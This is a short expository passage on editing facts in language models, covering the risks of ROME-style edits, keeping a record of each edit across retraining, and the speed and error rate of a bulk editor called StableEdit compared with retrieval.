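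A correction made by editing needs testing before release. He et al. cite work in which a single ROME edit wrecked a model. The developer also has to record each edit, because the old error would return if the next version were trained from the unedited weights.

The newer editors may suit a second job, keeping a long list of chosen facts current in a service with heavy traffic, where extra input on every question would cost too much. StableEdit makes 100,000 changes in three processor-hours, which is fast enough to run every night. After half a million updates, it still got more than a quarter of the edited questions wrong. That may be accurate enough for some services, but a developer would want to keep retrieval for any answer that has to be right.
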